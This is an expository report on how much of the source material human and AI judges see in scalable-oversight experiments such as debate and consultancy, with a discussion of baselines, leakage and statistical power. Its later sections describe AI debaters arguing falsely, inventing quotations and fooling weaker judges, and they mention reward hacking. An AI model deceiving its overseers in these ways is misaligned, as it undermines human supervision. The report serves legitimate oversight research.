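# Information access conditions for human judges in AI oversight experiments

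## What a judge sees, and why experiments limit it

Experiments on AI oversight test whether a person can tell a right answer from a wrong one when the AI knows more than the person does. In a typical case, the person gets two possible answers to a question about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, which they have not read. An AI that has read it argues for one of the answers, sometimes against a second AI that argues for the other, and supports its case with short quotations. The person then says which answer they think is right and how sure they are. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with skilled human debaters in some sessions and the language model GPT-4 in others. They chose fiction because nobody can work out the plot of an unfamiliar story from general knowledge.

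The *judge* is the person who decides, and the *source* is the material that settles the question (here a story, elsewhere an image or a document). In many recent experiments, the judge is an AI model instead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only AI judges (LLMs are large language models), because they cost less than people and let the researchers try more variations. Things that wouldn't fool a person may mislead a model, and vice versa, so it matters which kind of judge produced a result.

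### Why researchers build the gap on purpose

The story illustrates a larger problem. Developers steer AI systems partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and the system is trained to earn higher ratings. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, the training only teaches a system to sound truthful. Researchers looking for a better method call their goal *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, even after the models reach broadly human-level performance.

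Researchers can't measure how well people judge a very capable AI on questions no human can answer, because they wouldn't know the answers either and so couldn't count the judges' mistakes. They need a question whose answer they know and the judge doesn't, and the simplest way to get one is to take an answerable question and withhold some information from the judge. Bowman and colleagues (2022) gave another reason for this approach, that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. That reason has since weakened. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) could use a strong language model with lay judges on subjects like nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft without hiding any document, though they still had to pick subjects with a checkable right answer.

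Most of these designs descend from *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The AI sits between two groups of people, one less capable than the AI at some task and one more capable. The aim is to get the less capable group, working with the AI, to reach the judgments the more capable group would make. In one of Cotra's examples, people who know English but barely any French have to use a model to produce translations that would satisfy someone fluent in both.

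Bowman and colleagues spell out the three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith, but lack some knowledge or skill that it needs.
- The model has most of what the task needs, but nobody can rely on it to use that knowledge well.
- The experts can do the task properly, and they come in only at the end, to check the non-experts' work.

The test is fair because the experts enter late. If the non-experts could get help from an expert during training, their success would not show that they could manage in a future with no experts to ask. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a strict version that keeps the experts and their data out of training entirely.

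Many experiments use an answer key instead of live experts. Bowman and colleagues describe this as a relaxation of the design that makes it harder to know the best performance anyone could have got out of the model. For the story questions, the key comes from QuALITY, a public dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

### Debate and consultancy

Two procedures recur in nearly all of this work. In *debate*, two AIs (or two people playing their part) argue for opposite answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the bet that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The version that Michael and colleagues used goes like this:

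1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states a starting probability for each.
2. A random draw gives each debater one answer to defend.
3. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
4. The judge, the first debater and the second debater then take turns. The judge can ask questions, and updates the probabilities each time.
5. The judge ends the session when further argument no longer seems worth it, and the last probabilities count as the verdict.

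In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed debates at three rounds. In the simpler version, the judge only read the finished transcript.

If judges decide when a debate stops, they can prolong it to see more of the source text. Each debater in the Michael experiment may quote up to 250 characters a turn, so one round can expose up to 1.8% of an average story. After about 55 rounds the judge could have read the whole story, leaving no information gap between judge and debaters to study. Michael and colleagues therefore deducted points for each extra round. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who reaches 90% scores about −0.15. One extra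 round lowers the score about as much as slipping from 90% to 87%. Because the score is logarithmic, judges also do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

*Consultancy* is like debate without an opponent. One AI or person, the consultant, argues to the judge for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge doesn't know whether that answer is correct and questions the consultant before choosing. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text and quotation allowance so that a round of consultancy could hold as much material as a round of debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears only from a persuasive AI and can't check its claims.

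In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that consultancy can look artificially bad compared with debate when the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have given. They prefer *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for its own answer. Kenton and colleagues ran both kinds. The objection seems partly right, because some of debate's advantage over assigned consultancy comes from the consultant's answer being chosen at random. Below, "consultancy" alone means the assigned kind.

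### What the judge can be shown

The phrase "what the judge sees" covers five things that an experimenter can show or withhold separately: the source itself (the story), the AI's answer (the option it backs), its argument (the case it makes in its own words), its evidence (quotations, in the story experiments), and its working (the reasoning it writes out before it addresses anyone). Kenton and colleagues had their AI debaters write their thinking and their argument in separate sections, and showed the judge only the argument. In one of their conditions, Elasky and colleagues gave the AI judge the problem and the proposed answer, with no advocacy.

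The terms *full*, *partial* and *no access* refer only to the judge's access to the source itself. With full access, the judge can see the whole source and has enough time to use it. With no access, the judge sees none of it, not even an excerpt, though an AI may still describe it. Partial access is everything in between, and researchers have four main ways of producing it.

The most common way to limit what a judge sees is to let an interested party choose excerpts. The debaters have the full story, but the judge reads only the parts chosen by debaters who want to win. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a quotation tool that marked exact matches with the text, and told judges to trust only those. An excerpt that has passed this kind of check is a *verified quotation*. Without the check, as they note, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that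 answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. The check covers only the wording, so it can't reveal whether the next sentence of the story changes the meaning.

Masking is the visual counterpart. The judge sees a mostly covered image, and the visible parts are chosen either at random or by a debater. The method goes back to the 2018 debate proposal, which included image experiments that Elasky and colleagues describe as debaters revealing information to a limited judge.

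A time limit restricts how much judges can read without hiding any of the text. Bowman and colleagues gave people the complete story but only five minutes, when reading it properly takes 15 to 30. Participants could also question an AI assistant, and the time limit was meant to make them need it. Unlike in the quotation experiments, the judge chooses which parts to read. The researcher therefore has less control over the size of the information gap, since a good skimmer gets more of the story than a slow reader does.

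The last way is to limit how many checks the judge makes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically, on the premise that human time is among the most expensive resources in oversight. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must inspect for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict, whatever the other debater does. One of the paper's protocols keeps this number small when the question is the outcome of a long computation made of simple logic steps, each with two inputs.

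1. The first debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step.
2. The second, Bob, either accepts the lot or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads which step Bob named, then looks up three values, namely Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

For a computation of *s* steps, Bob's pointer takes log₂(*s*) bits to read, so the judge inspects log₂(*s*) + 3 bits in total, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Because the judge could look anywhere, Alice has to write as if any part might be checked. This judge is an idealised procedure that never misreads a bit. The theorem doesn't cover human judges, and a tired person checking one line of a contract is much less reliable.

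The published papers do not keep to these distinctions. Khan and colleagues write that their judges have "no access to the text", but in the same paragraph describe the tool that lets debaters show those judges quotations from it. The summary diagram in Kenton and colleagues likewise has judges who don't get to see the article, although debaters pass them extracts. Bowman writes more carefully in his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that judges "do not see the story, except through short excerpts". All of these count as partial access in this report. The distinction matters because a judge with 250 characters of genuine text can test a claim against it, rather than only weighing one claim against another.

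### Information gaps and skill gaps

Limiting a judge's access creates an *information gap*, in which the AI has seen material that the judge has not. In a *skill gap*, both can see the same material, but the AI understands it better. If giving the judge the source and plenty of time to read it would put the judge level with the AI, the gap is one of information; otherwise, it is one of skill.

| Experiment | Judge | What the judge sees of the source | Access | Gap |
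|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations the debaters choose | Partial | Information |
| Khan and colleagues | People, AI models | Verified quotations the debaters choose | Partial | Information |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed stories | People | Whatever they can read in five minutes | Partial | Information |
| Kenton and colleagues, questions with an article | AI models | Verified passages the debaters choose | Partial | Information, plus skill where the judge is a weaker model |
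| Kenton and colleagues, questions without an article | AI models | The whole question, as the debaters see it | Full | Skill, where the judge is a weaker model |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | The whole problem and the proposed answer | Full | Skill |

Researchers often use information gaps because they are easy to set up. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested early on that researchers take people who could do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. Ordinary readers can serve as judges, and the researcher knows exactly what information the AI has that the judge lacks.

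Hiding the source from the judge may create the wrong kind of gap. Kenton and colleagues argue that superhuman AI will probably differ from people in mathematics, logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should ideally use differences like those as well. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both list this among the limitations of their own work. Elasky and colleagues raise a more specific worry. When the source is hidden, debate might help merely by supplying the right passage, and a judge who can use that passage has not shown that they can follow an argument at the edge of their ability. Elasky and colleagues' own tasks, which are programming problems and grid puzzles, have no hidden passage. The AI judge sees the proposed solution and has to work out whether it is correct.

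A gap in expertise is hard to separate from a gap in access to information. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the human judges are lay people, and neither they nor the AI debaters have access to a source during the debate. But the model learned a great deal about fusion in training that the judge has never read, and it may well be better at reasoning about it. The judge could close some of that gap with an afternoon in a library, though nobody can say beforehand how much. This is closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for, but the gap is harder to measure. For their AI judges, Carro and colleagues use benchmark rankings to establish that the debater is the stronger model, and they call that measure limited.

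## Choosing the material and measuring the lowest and highest scores

An experiment that hides the source works only if the judge can't answer without it. This rules out most ordinary test questions, because people already know something about topics like photosynthesis or the French Revolution, and a judge who leans towards the right answer may reach it whatever the AI argues. Researchers therefore look for texts that settle the question and that almost nobody has read. Both Michael et al. and Khan et al. chose science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so a judge is unlikely to have read any particular one.

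Long stories also help when the debaters are AI models. Khan and colleagues found that on standard exam questions, a model defending a wrong answer often conceded, probably because it had been trained to be honest. A long story usually contains enough ambiguous lines for a debater to make some case for a wrong reading, which gives the judge a real choice.

Hiding a text from judges creates an information gap only if they need the text to answer the question. Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were all AI models, included BoolQ, a dataset that pairs questions with short articles, and noted that judges may not need the articles.

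### How QuALITY sorts its questions

The story questions come from *QuALITY* (2021). Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Two groups of annotators then answered the questions under very different conditions.

The timed annotators read the question and the options, then pressed a button to reveal the text, which they could skim or search for keywords for 40 seconds. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to answer. Five people did this for every question. If most of them got it wrong and the question also passed the untimed check, it went into a subset called HARD.

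The untimed annotators read the text carefully and answered all 20 questions, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Three or five annotators answered each question. They also rated whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. Pang and colleagues dropped every question that had no majority answer or that most annotators found unclear. This left 6,737 of the original 7,620 questions, and almost exactly half of the 6,737 are HARD.

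Oversight experiments need both timed and untimed annotators. If the timed annotators fail, a quick skim isn't enough to answer the question, but they would also fail on a question that made no sense. The untimed annotators' success rules that out by showing that the text contains the answer.

The HARD label still lets in some questions that suit a debate badly. Even in that subset, about 19% of the ratings said that a reader needed only a sentence or two of the text. One well-chosen quotation could settle a question like that, and the judge would hardly have to weigh any arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore filtered more strictly, and kept a question only if:

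- every untimed annotator chose the right answer;
- fewer than half of the timed annotators did;
- every untimed annotator called the question answerable and unambiguous;
- the average rating for how much text a reader needed was at least 1.5, where 1 means a sentence or two and 2 means a long paragraph or two;
- the answer that the writer had in mind matched the one the annotators voted for.

They then kept two of the four options, the right answer and the wrong answer that annotators had named as the best distractor. For the human judges, they checked every pair by hand and threw out questions with options such as "all of the above". Taking one question per story left 200 usable questions, and they used 47 of these in the main test. Kenton and colleagues instead paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, which is probably easier for a judge without the text to rule out.

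The filtering removes the questions on which careful readers disagree, and oversight may well be hardest on those. A score on the filtered set measures only how well judges do when a clear answer exists and the text supports it.

### The lowest score: no source and no help

A judge's score means little without something to compare it with. The *question-only baseline* is the score of judges who see the question and the candidate answers, but neither the source nor any AI argument. With two options, random guessing would score about 50%. If judges do clearly better than that, they may be picking up cues in the wording, know the subject, or remember the text itself. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

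The wording of a question and its answer options can be enough to score well above chance. Pang and colleagues trained language models to answer four-option QuALITY questions without the passages, where chance is 25%. The best model scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the HARD subset. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment saw only the questions and two answer options, and scored 60%, where chance is 50%.

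For AI judges, the bigger worry is that they may remember the text from training. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 39.49% of QuALITY's four-option questions correctly without the passages. After further training on 455 million tokens (word fragments) of artificial text generated from the passages, it answered 56.22% correctly, still without seeing the passages while answering. An AI judge can likewise know a story that the experiment hides from it if its training data covered that story.

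If judges can already answer most of the questions from general knowledge, an oversight method has almost no room to improve their accuracy. Carro and colleagues asked five commercial models their science and technology questions before any debate, and the models scored between about 85% and 93%.

Carro and colleagues asked every judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate and again afterwards, instead of using a separate question-only group. Their human judges' scores rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low starting score. This design reveals starting differences between groups that a comparison of final scores alone would miss. For example, the people who later judged consultancies started at 51.3%, ten points above the debate group. But people who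 have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it.

### The highest score: the whole source and plenty of time

The *full-text baseline* is the score of judges who can read the whole source. When careful readers get a question wrong, often its wording is ambiguous or the official answer is mistaken, so it would be unfair to blame debate for failing on it. An AI judge may also score low because it can't make good use of a long text.

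Kenton and colleagues measured this score for every AI judge on their tasks with articles. All the models did best when they simply read the article, better than with debate or consultancy.

Khan and colleagues did not measure the highest score for their human judges. They borrowed a figure of 89% from Pang and colleagues, who had recruited new annotators to estimate human accuracy on HARD questions. That figure is for the majority vote of three people choosing among four options, whereas Khan's judges worked alone and chose between two. A vote of three is usually more accurate than one person, which suggests 89% is too high for a single judge. But having fewer options and cleaner questions should raise accuracy, probably by more. Khan and colleagues call 89% a lower bound, which seems reasonable.

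The true figure may also be below 100%, even though every untimed annotator got these questions right. If a typical reader has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, three readers will all get it right 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so many questions that some readers would miss still pass the filter.

Michael and colleagues used similar questions but estimated the ceiling differently. After each session, they asked the debaters, who had read the story, how correct the official answer was. The debaters called it completely arguable about 10% of the time and thought it wrong about 3% of the time. The researchers counted each arguable case as a coin flip and estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%. This figure estimates how reliable the answer key is, and readers could score higher by guessing which answer the question writer wanted.

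### Performance gap recovered

With both baselines in hand, a researcher can work out how far a method of oversight lifts a judge from the lower score towards the higher one. This is the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (score with the method − question-only score) ÷ (full-text score − question-only score)

A value of 0% means that the help did not improve the judge's score, and 100% means that it improved the score as much as reading the source would. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% with the question only, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. With the borrowed 89% as the full-text score, debate recovers (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60) = 28 ÷ 29, or about 97% of the gap, and consultancy recovers 18 ÷ 29, or about 62%.

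The 97% figure, which makes debate look almost as good as reading the story, depends heavily on a full-text score that nobody measured on these questions.

| Full-text score | Gap recovered by debate | Gap recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (borrowed) | 97% | 62% |
| 95% | 80% | 51% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

Debate recovers about 1.6 times as much of the gap as consultancy, whichever full-text score we choose, because that score cancels out of the ratio.

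The question-only score doesn't cancel, and it is uncertain too. The 60% comes from 480 judgments on a separate set of 24 questions, not from the 47 questions in the main test. If the test questions were harder to guess, and people would have scored only 50% on them, consultancy's share would rise from 62% to 72% (with the full-text score at 89%), while debate's would stay at 97%. The 60% is also uncertain because 24 questions is a small sample, even with 480 judgments.

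For AI judges, Khan and colleagues measured both the lowest and highest scores themselves. The judge scored 48% with only the question and 92.5% with the full text. Debate raised its score to 75.6%, about 62% of the way from the lowest score to the highest, and consultancy raised it to 54%, about 13% of the way. These figures are firmer than those for human judges, but they describe a different kind of judge.

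The ratio becomes very unstable when the baselines are close together. If they are five points apart, a two-point error in the judge's score changes the ratio by 40 percentage points, so it is safer to report the underlying scores as well.

### Ways the answer can leak

Even with an obscure story and good questions, judges can get the answer from something other than the arguments and evidence. Some may already know the story. To check for this, Michael and colleagues had the judge state the odds of each answer before the debate began. Almost no judges started with a real opinion. They put the odds between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%.

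Stated odds can hide a weak but useful hunch, though. A judge who gave the right answer 52% every time would look neutral but would score 100% if forced to choose. Khan and colleagues forced a choice by using a form that didn't accept 50%, so their 60% result doesn't contradict the near-even odds in the other experiment. An experiment can ask for odds to find judges who recognise the story, and also force a choice to find questions that people can guess.

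Information also leaks when a judge gets a second question about the same story, because the judge has already read quotations from it and heard two people argue about the plot. Both research teams allowed each human judge only one question per story. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five per story for AI judges, which don't remember earlier sessions.

Michael and colleagues noticed that the debater arguing for the wrong answer often took longer to write, presumably because a wrong answer is harder to defend. A judge who saw each statement as it arrived could have learned to favor the faster writer, so the researchers' software withheld both statements until both debaters had finished.

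A longer transcript can hold more evidence, so one method might beat another merely by showing the judge more. Khan and colleagues capped all transcripts at 900 words, with up to 150 words for each debater's argument and 300 for each consultant's. There is a further reason to cap length with AI judges, because GPT-4-Turbo tended to favour the longer arguments when the researchers told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words.

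A cap doesn't guarantee that both sides use their full allowance, so recording what judges actually saw is worthwhile. In Michael and colleagues' sessions with human debaters and consultants, judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates. Judges' higher accuracy in debates therefore can't be due to seeing more of the text.

AI judges may have seen the story in training. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had, since the Gutenberg texts are public. That does no harm when GPT-4 is a debater, because debaters get the story anyway, but it would spoil the experiment if GPT-4 were the judge. Researchers can check for this by running the question-only baseline on every judge model, using the same questions as the experiment. The 48% in Khan and colleagues' experiment is reassuring, but a quotation might still lead the model to recall a story when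 the question alone does not. Stories written after the model's training data was collected would be safer.

AI debaters and consultants bring leaks of their own, and Khan and colleagues describe several:

- **Different instructions.** When they gave the debater with the wrong answer special tips on deception, judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. Giving both debaters the same instructions avoids this.
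- **Concessions.** A debater that gives up hands the judge the answer, and the method looks better than it is. The researchers read many transcripts to catch this. They also improved their debaters by how often they won from both sides, since choosing instructions that raised the judge's accuracy would have rewarded concessions.
- **Answer order.** AI judges often favour whichever answer is in a certain position, so the researchers had them judge each transcript twice, with the order swapped. Kenton and colleagues found that random order gave much the same average accuracy at half the cost. Human judges leaned towards a position mostly in the question-only condition, where they had little else to go on.
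- **Predictable consultants.** If every judge met exactly as many honest consultants as dishonest ones, someone who had agreed with the last several could guess that a liar was due. The researchers drew each consultant's answer at random. They then worked out accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two, so that an uneven draw wouldn't distort the result.

### How many judgments an experiment needs

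Suppose that judges are really right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, the scores that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters and consultants. A small experiment could easily miss a difference of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of judgments needed in each condition is roughly:

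*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, not the 84% accuracy. The part in square brackets measures how much single judgments vary. It equals 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.3268, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.3268 ÷ 0.01, or about 256 judgments per condition and 512 in total. Smaller differences require far more judgments, and telling 84% from 79% would take about 940 per condition.

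Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, which gives only about a one in two chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. They did detect a difference (*p* = 0.04), but small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because chance variation that inflates the measured difference also makes it more likely to be significant. Their result is better evidence that debate beat consultancy than that it did so by ten points.

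The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent. If five people judge the same easy question, all five are likely to get it right, so their judgments provide less information than five judgments of different questions. The usual correction is to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgments per question and *ρ* measures how alike those judgments are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With five judgments per question and an illustrative *ρ* of 0.1, the 256 becomes about 358. The same correction applies when one person contributes several judgments.

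Extra judges can't make up for too few questions. At the same *ρ* of 0.1, even an unlimited number of judges answering 20 questions would give no more information than 200 independent judgments, fewer than the 256 needed.

Using the same people and questions in both conditions can recover some of this, because an easy question or a sharp judge then raises both scores, and the effect partly cancels out in the comparison. Khan and colleagues had every judge use every method, rotated the questions among them, and generated a new transcript each time so that two people judging the same question didn't read the same arguments.

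Michael and colleagues had a messier sample, since they added consultancy partway through and the mix of judges changed over the months. They reran the comparison with a statistical model that gave each judge an individual level of skill. The difference between debate and consultancy was still statistically significant, but barely (*p* = 0.0487). They also found no clear sign that debates on the same question tended to end the same way, though with an average of about 1.5 debates per question, they were unlikely to detect such a pattern.

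Carro and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, which is good practice, but they assumed a conventional "medium" effect. This gave a minimum of 200 people across five experimental conditions, or 40 per condition. With 40 people in each of two conditions and accuracy near 50%, a simple comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 30 percentage points or more. They ended up with 507 people, roughly 100 per condition, which lowers the detectable difference to about 20 points. Their main finding for debate comes from comparing the same people before and after, which can detect smaller changes because each judge serves as their own baseline.

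## Full access: testing skill when nothing is hidden

So far, judges who could read the whole source have only supplied a reference score. If they also get an AI's arguments, a full-access experiment tests skill by measuring whether they judge better or worse with the arguments than alone.

Full-access experiments are closer to the long-run problem than experiments that hide a document from the judge. An advanced system may write a proof or a computer program that people can read from beginning to end and still can't check.

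Full access is harder to study than restricted access. With nothing hidden, the question-only and full-text baselines are the same number, the judge's score when working alone. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge with the same information as the debaters can draw on its own knowledge and ignore the debate.

A high starting score can also make a good debate look useless. Suppose that a judge working alone is right a share *a* of the time, and that the AI's arguments correct a share *c* of the wrong answers but overturn a share *h* of the right ones. The judge's new accuracy is:

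*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If a debate corrects 60% of wrong answers and overturns 10% of right ones, a judge who starts at 50% accuracy ends at 75%, while one who starts at 85% ends at 85.5%. Hiding a story from judges lowers their starting accuracy towards 50%, where the benefit of debate is easy to see.

Comparisons of debate with consultancy also need a baseline in which the judge works alone. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy but no better than they do alone, consultancy hurt their performance and debate didn't improve it.

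### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University tried to create a large skill gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots with five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of which GPT-4 had made up. AI models argued about which output was right, in debates and in consultancies. The judges could also use a search engine, since the code alone doesn't explain what Python's symbols mean.

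Both of the wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on a question about a function that took the numbers 8 and 3. The function looks like the standard routine for writing a number in another base, which would give 22 for 8 in base 3. But this version subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3, so it records the remainders when 8, 5 and 2 are divided by 3. Each remainder is 2, so the output is 222. Anyone who knows what the symbols mean can work this out with a pencil.

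| Pilot | Questions | AI model | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Easy | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ten verdicts are far too few to rank the two methods. Even if debate and consultancy were equally good, two errors would both occur under the same method nearly half the time.

The researchers were more troubled that judges went wrong in only one of the 20 consultancies. They had wanted to study an AI that could exploit a person's ignorance, which required the dishonest consultants to fool people fairly often.

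The transcripts help explain why. One consultant had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with the word "I" would find one in "Hello world", and appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic. Another claimed that 14 is less than 5. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and about 66% when the consultant argued for it. With ten consultancies, that difference may be chance, but the false arguments clearly weren't persuading judges.

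The post attributes the problem to the models' training. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed every such hint. On easy questions it still refused or switched to the correct side. It was more willing to defend a wrong answer on harder questions, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes on them. The researchers also gave the models a step-by-step record of the program running, and had another copy of Claude falsify the record for the wrong side. This improved the arguments only slightly. The search engine didn't help much either, because judges rarely used it and sometimes searched only for the name of a variable.

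The post concludes that the setting was invalid and that the result shouldn't count against debate. That seems right, but the pilots can't show which part of the setting failed. One judge reported working through a computation step by step and solving it alone. If others could do the same, the questions were too easy for these judges, and a better liar wouldn't have fixed that. A third condition, with judges answering without any AI, would have shown whether the problem was easy questions or a weak liar.

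### AI judges with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges and ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted from it. In the other six, which covered subjects like mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and four different models served as the judge. All of these models are now long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

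The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone, without the article. It leaves out one task that used images.

| AI judge | Debaters had a hidden article | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

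Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but judges could often have done as well by ignoring the debaters and consultants. Debate gave a clear benefit only when the debaters could reveal parts of an article that judges couldn't otherwise see.

The judges also seem to have relied less on the debaters when they could see everything. Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy on the tasks with a hidden article but made little difference on the others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who can't get the information themselves depend more on what debaters tell them.

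Even with full access, judges could still be misled by an AI. On text questions where nothing was hidden, consultants who could choose which answer to defend chose the correct one 84% of the time, and judges tended to agree with them whether they were right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the first AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. As a result, the weaker judges became less accurate overall.

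Khan and colleagues had already found much the same in early tests. They used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten public benchmarks, so the judge had the same information and ability as the debaters. Debate beat GPT-4 working alone on only one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The comparison was demanding because they measured debate against the best of several ways of prompting the model alone on each benchmark. They also tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively.

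They then tried a real skill gap, with Claude 2 judging debates between GPT-4 models, and again found no improvement. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

Later attempts have had mixed results. Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on coding and reasoning tasks, using GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and also two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Debate did no better than consultancy with either pair of models. Elasky, Goyal and colleagues later found that debate helped in three of five pairings, the ones where the AI critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

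*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) creates a skill gap more directly. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI rather than people.) The researchers turned off the AI judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. One debater, Alice, gave an answer, and another, Bob, criticised it. When the debate ended there, the accuracy of the weakened judge's verdicts fell much faster during training than a normal judge's. Letting Alice reply slowed the decline to about the normal judge's rate, although the verdicts were less accurate from the start.

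The paper also describes Bob inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, instead of checking the mathematics. This easily fooled the judge. Full access protects a judge from such tricks only if the judge checks the original material.

### People judging without a document

Carro and colleagues used specialist facts, rather than programmers' questions, to find a skill gap between people and AI. Their human judges saw two statements and had to pick the true one. In one pair, the first statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the second was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns per side of up to 100 words each.

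Strictly speaking, the judges had no access, because they never saw anything that would settle the question, such as a report on the fusion experiment. If they doubted one of Claude's figures, they had nothing to check it against. This can look like full access because the debaters had no document either.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers correct) before debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.25% (41 of 80) before and 48.75% (39 of 80) after. Only some of the study's 507 participants were in these two conditions.

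With 92 people, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Part of the debate group's 16-point rise may also be due to an unluckily low starting score. In two of the study's other experiments, participants also answered a question and then read a debate about it before discussing it in a group. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. This gain of about ten points is smaller but more believable, and the final score is clearly above chance.

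AI judges benefited less consistently. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the AI judges probably knew most of the facts already. If that explanation is right, human judges may also have gained largely from new information. They learned things about fusion and supersonic aircraft from the debates, which is different from getting help to follow reasoning that was beyond them.

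### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who were far from neutral on the subject: 34 people in the United States with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They then questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds and decided again.

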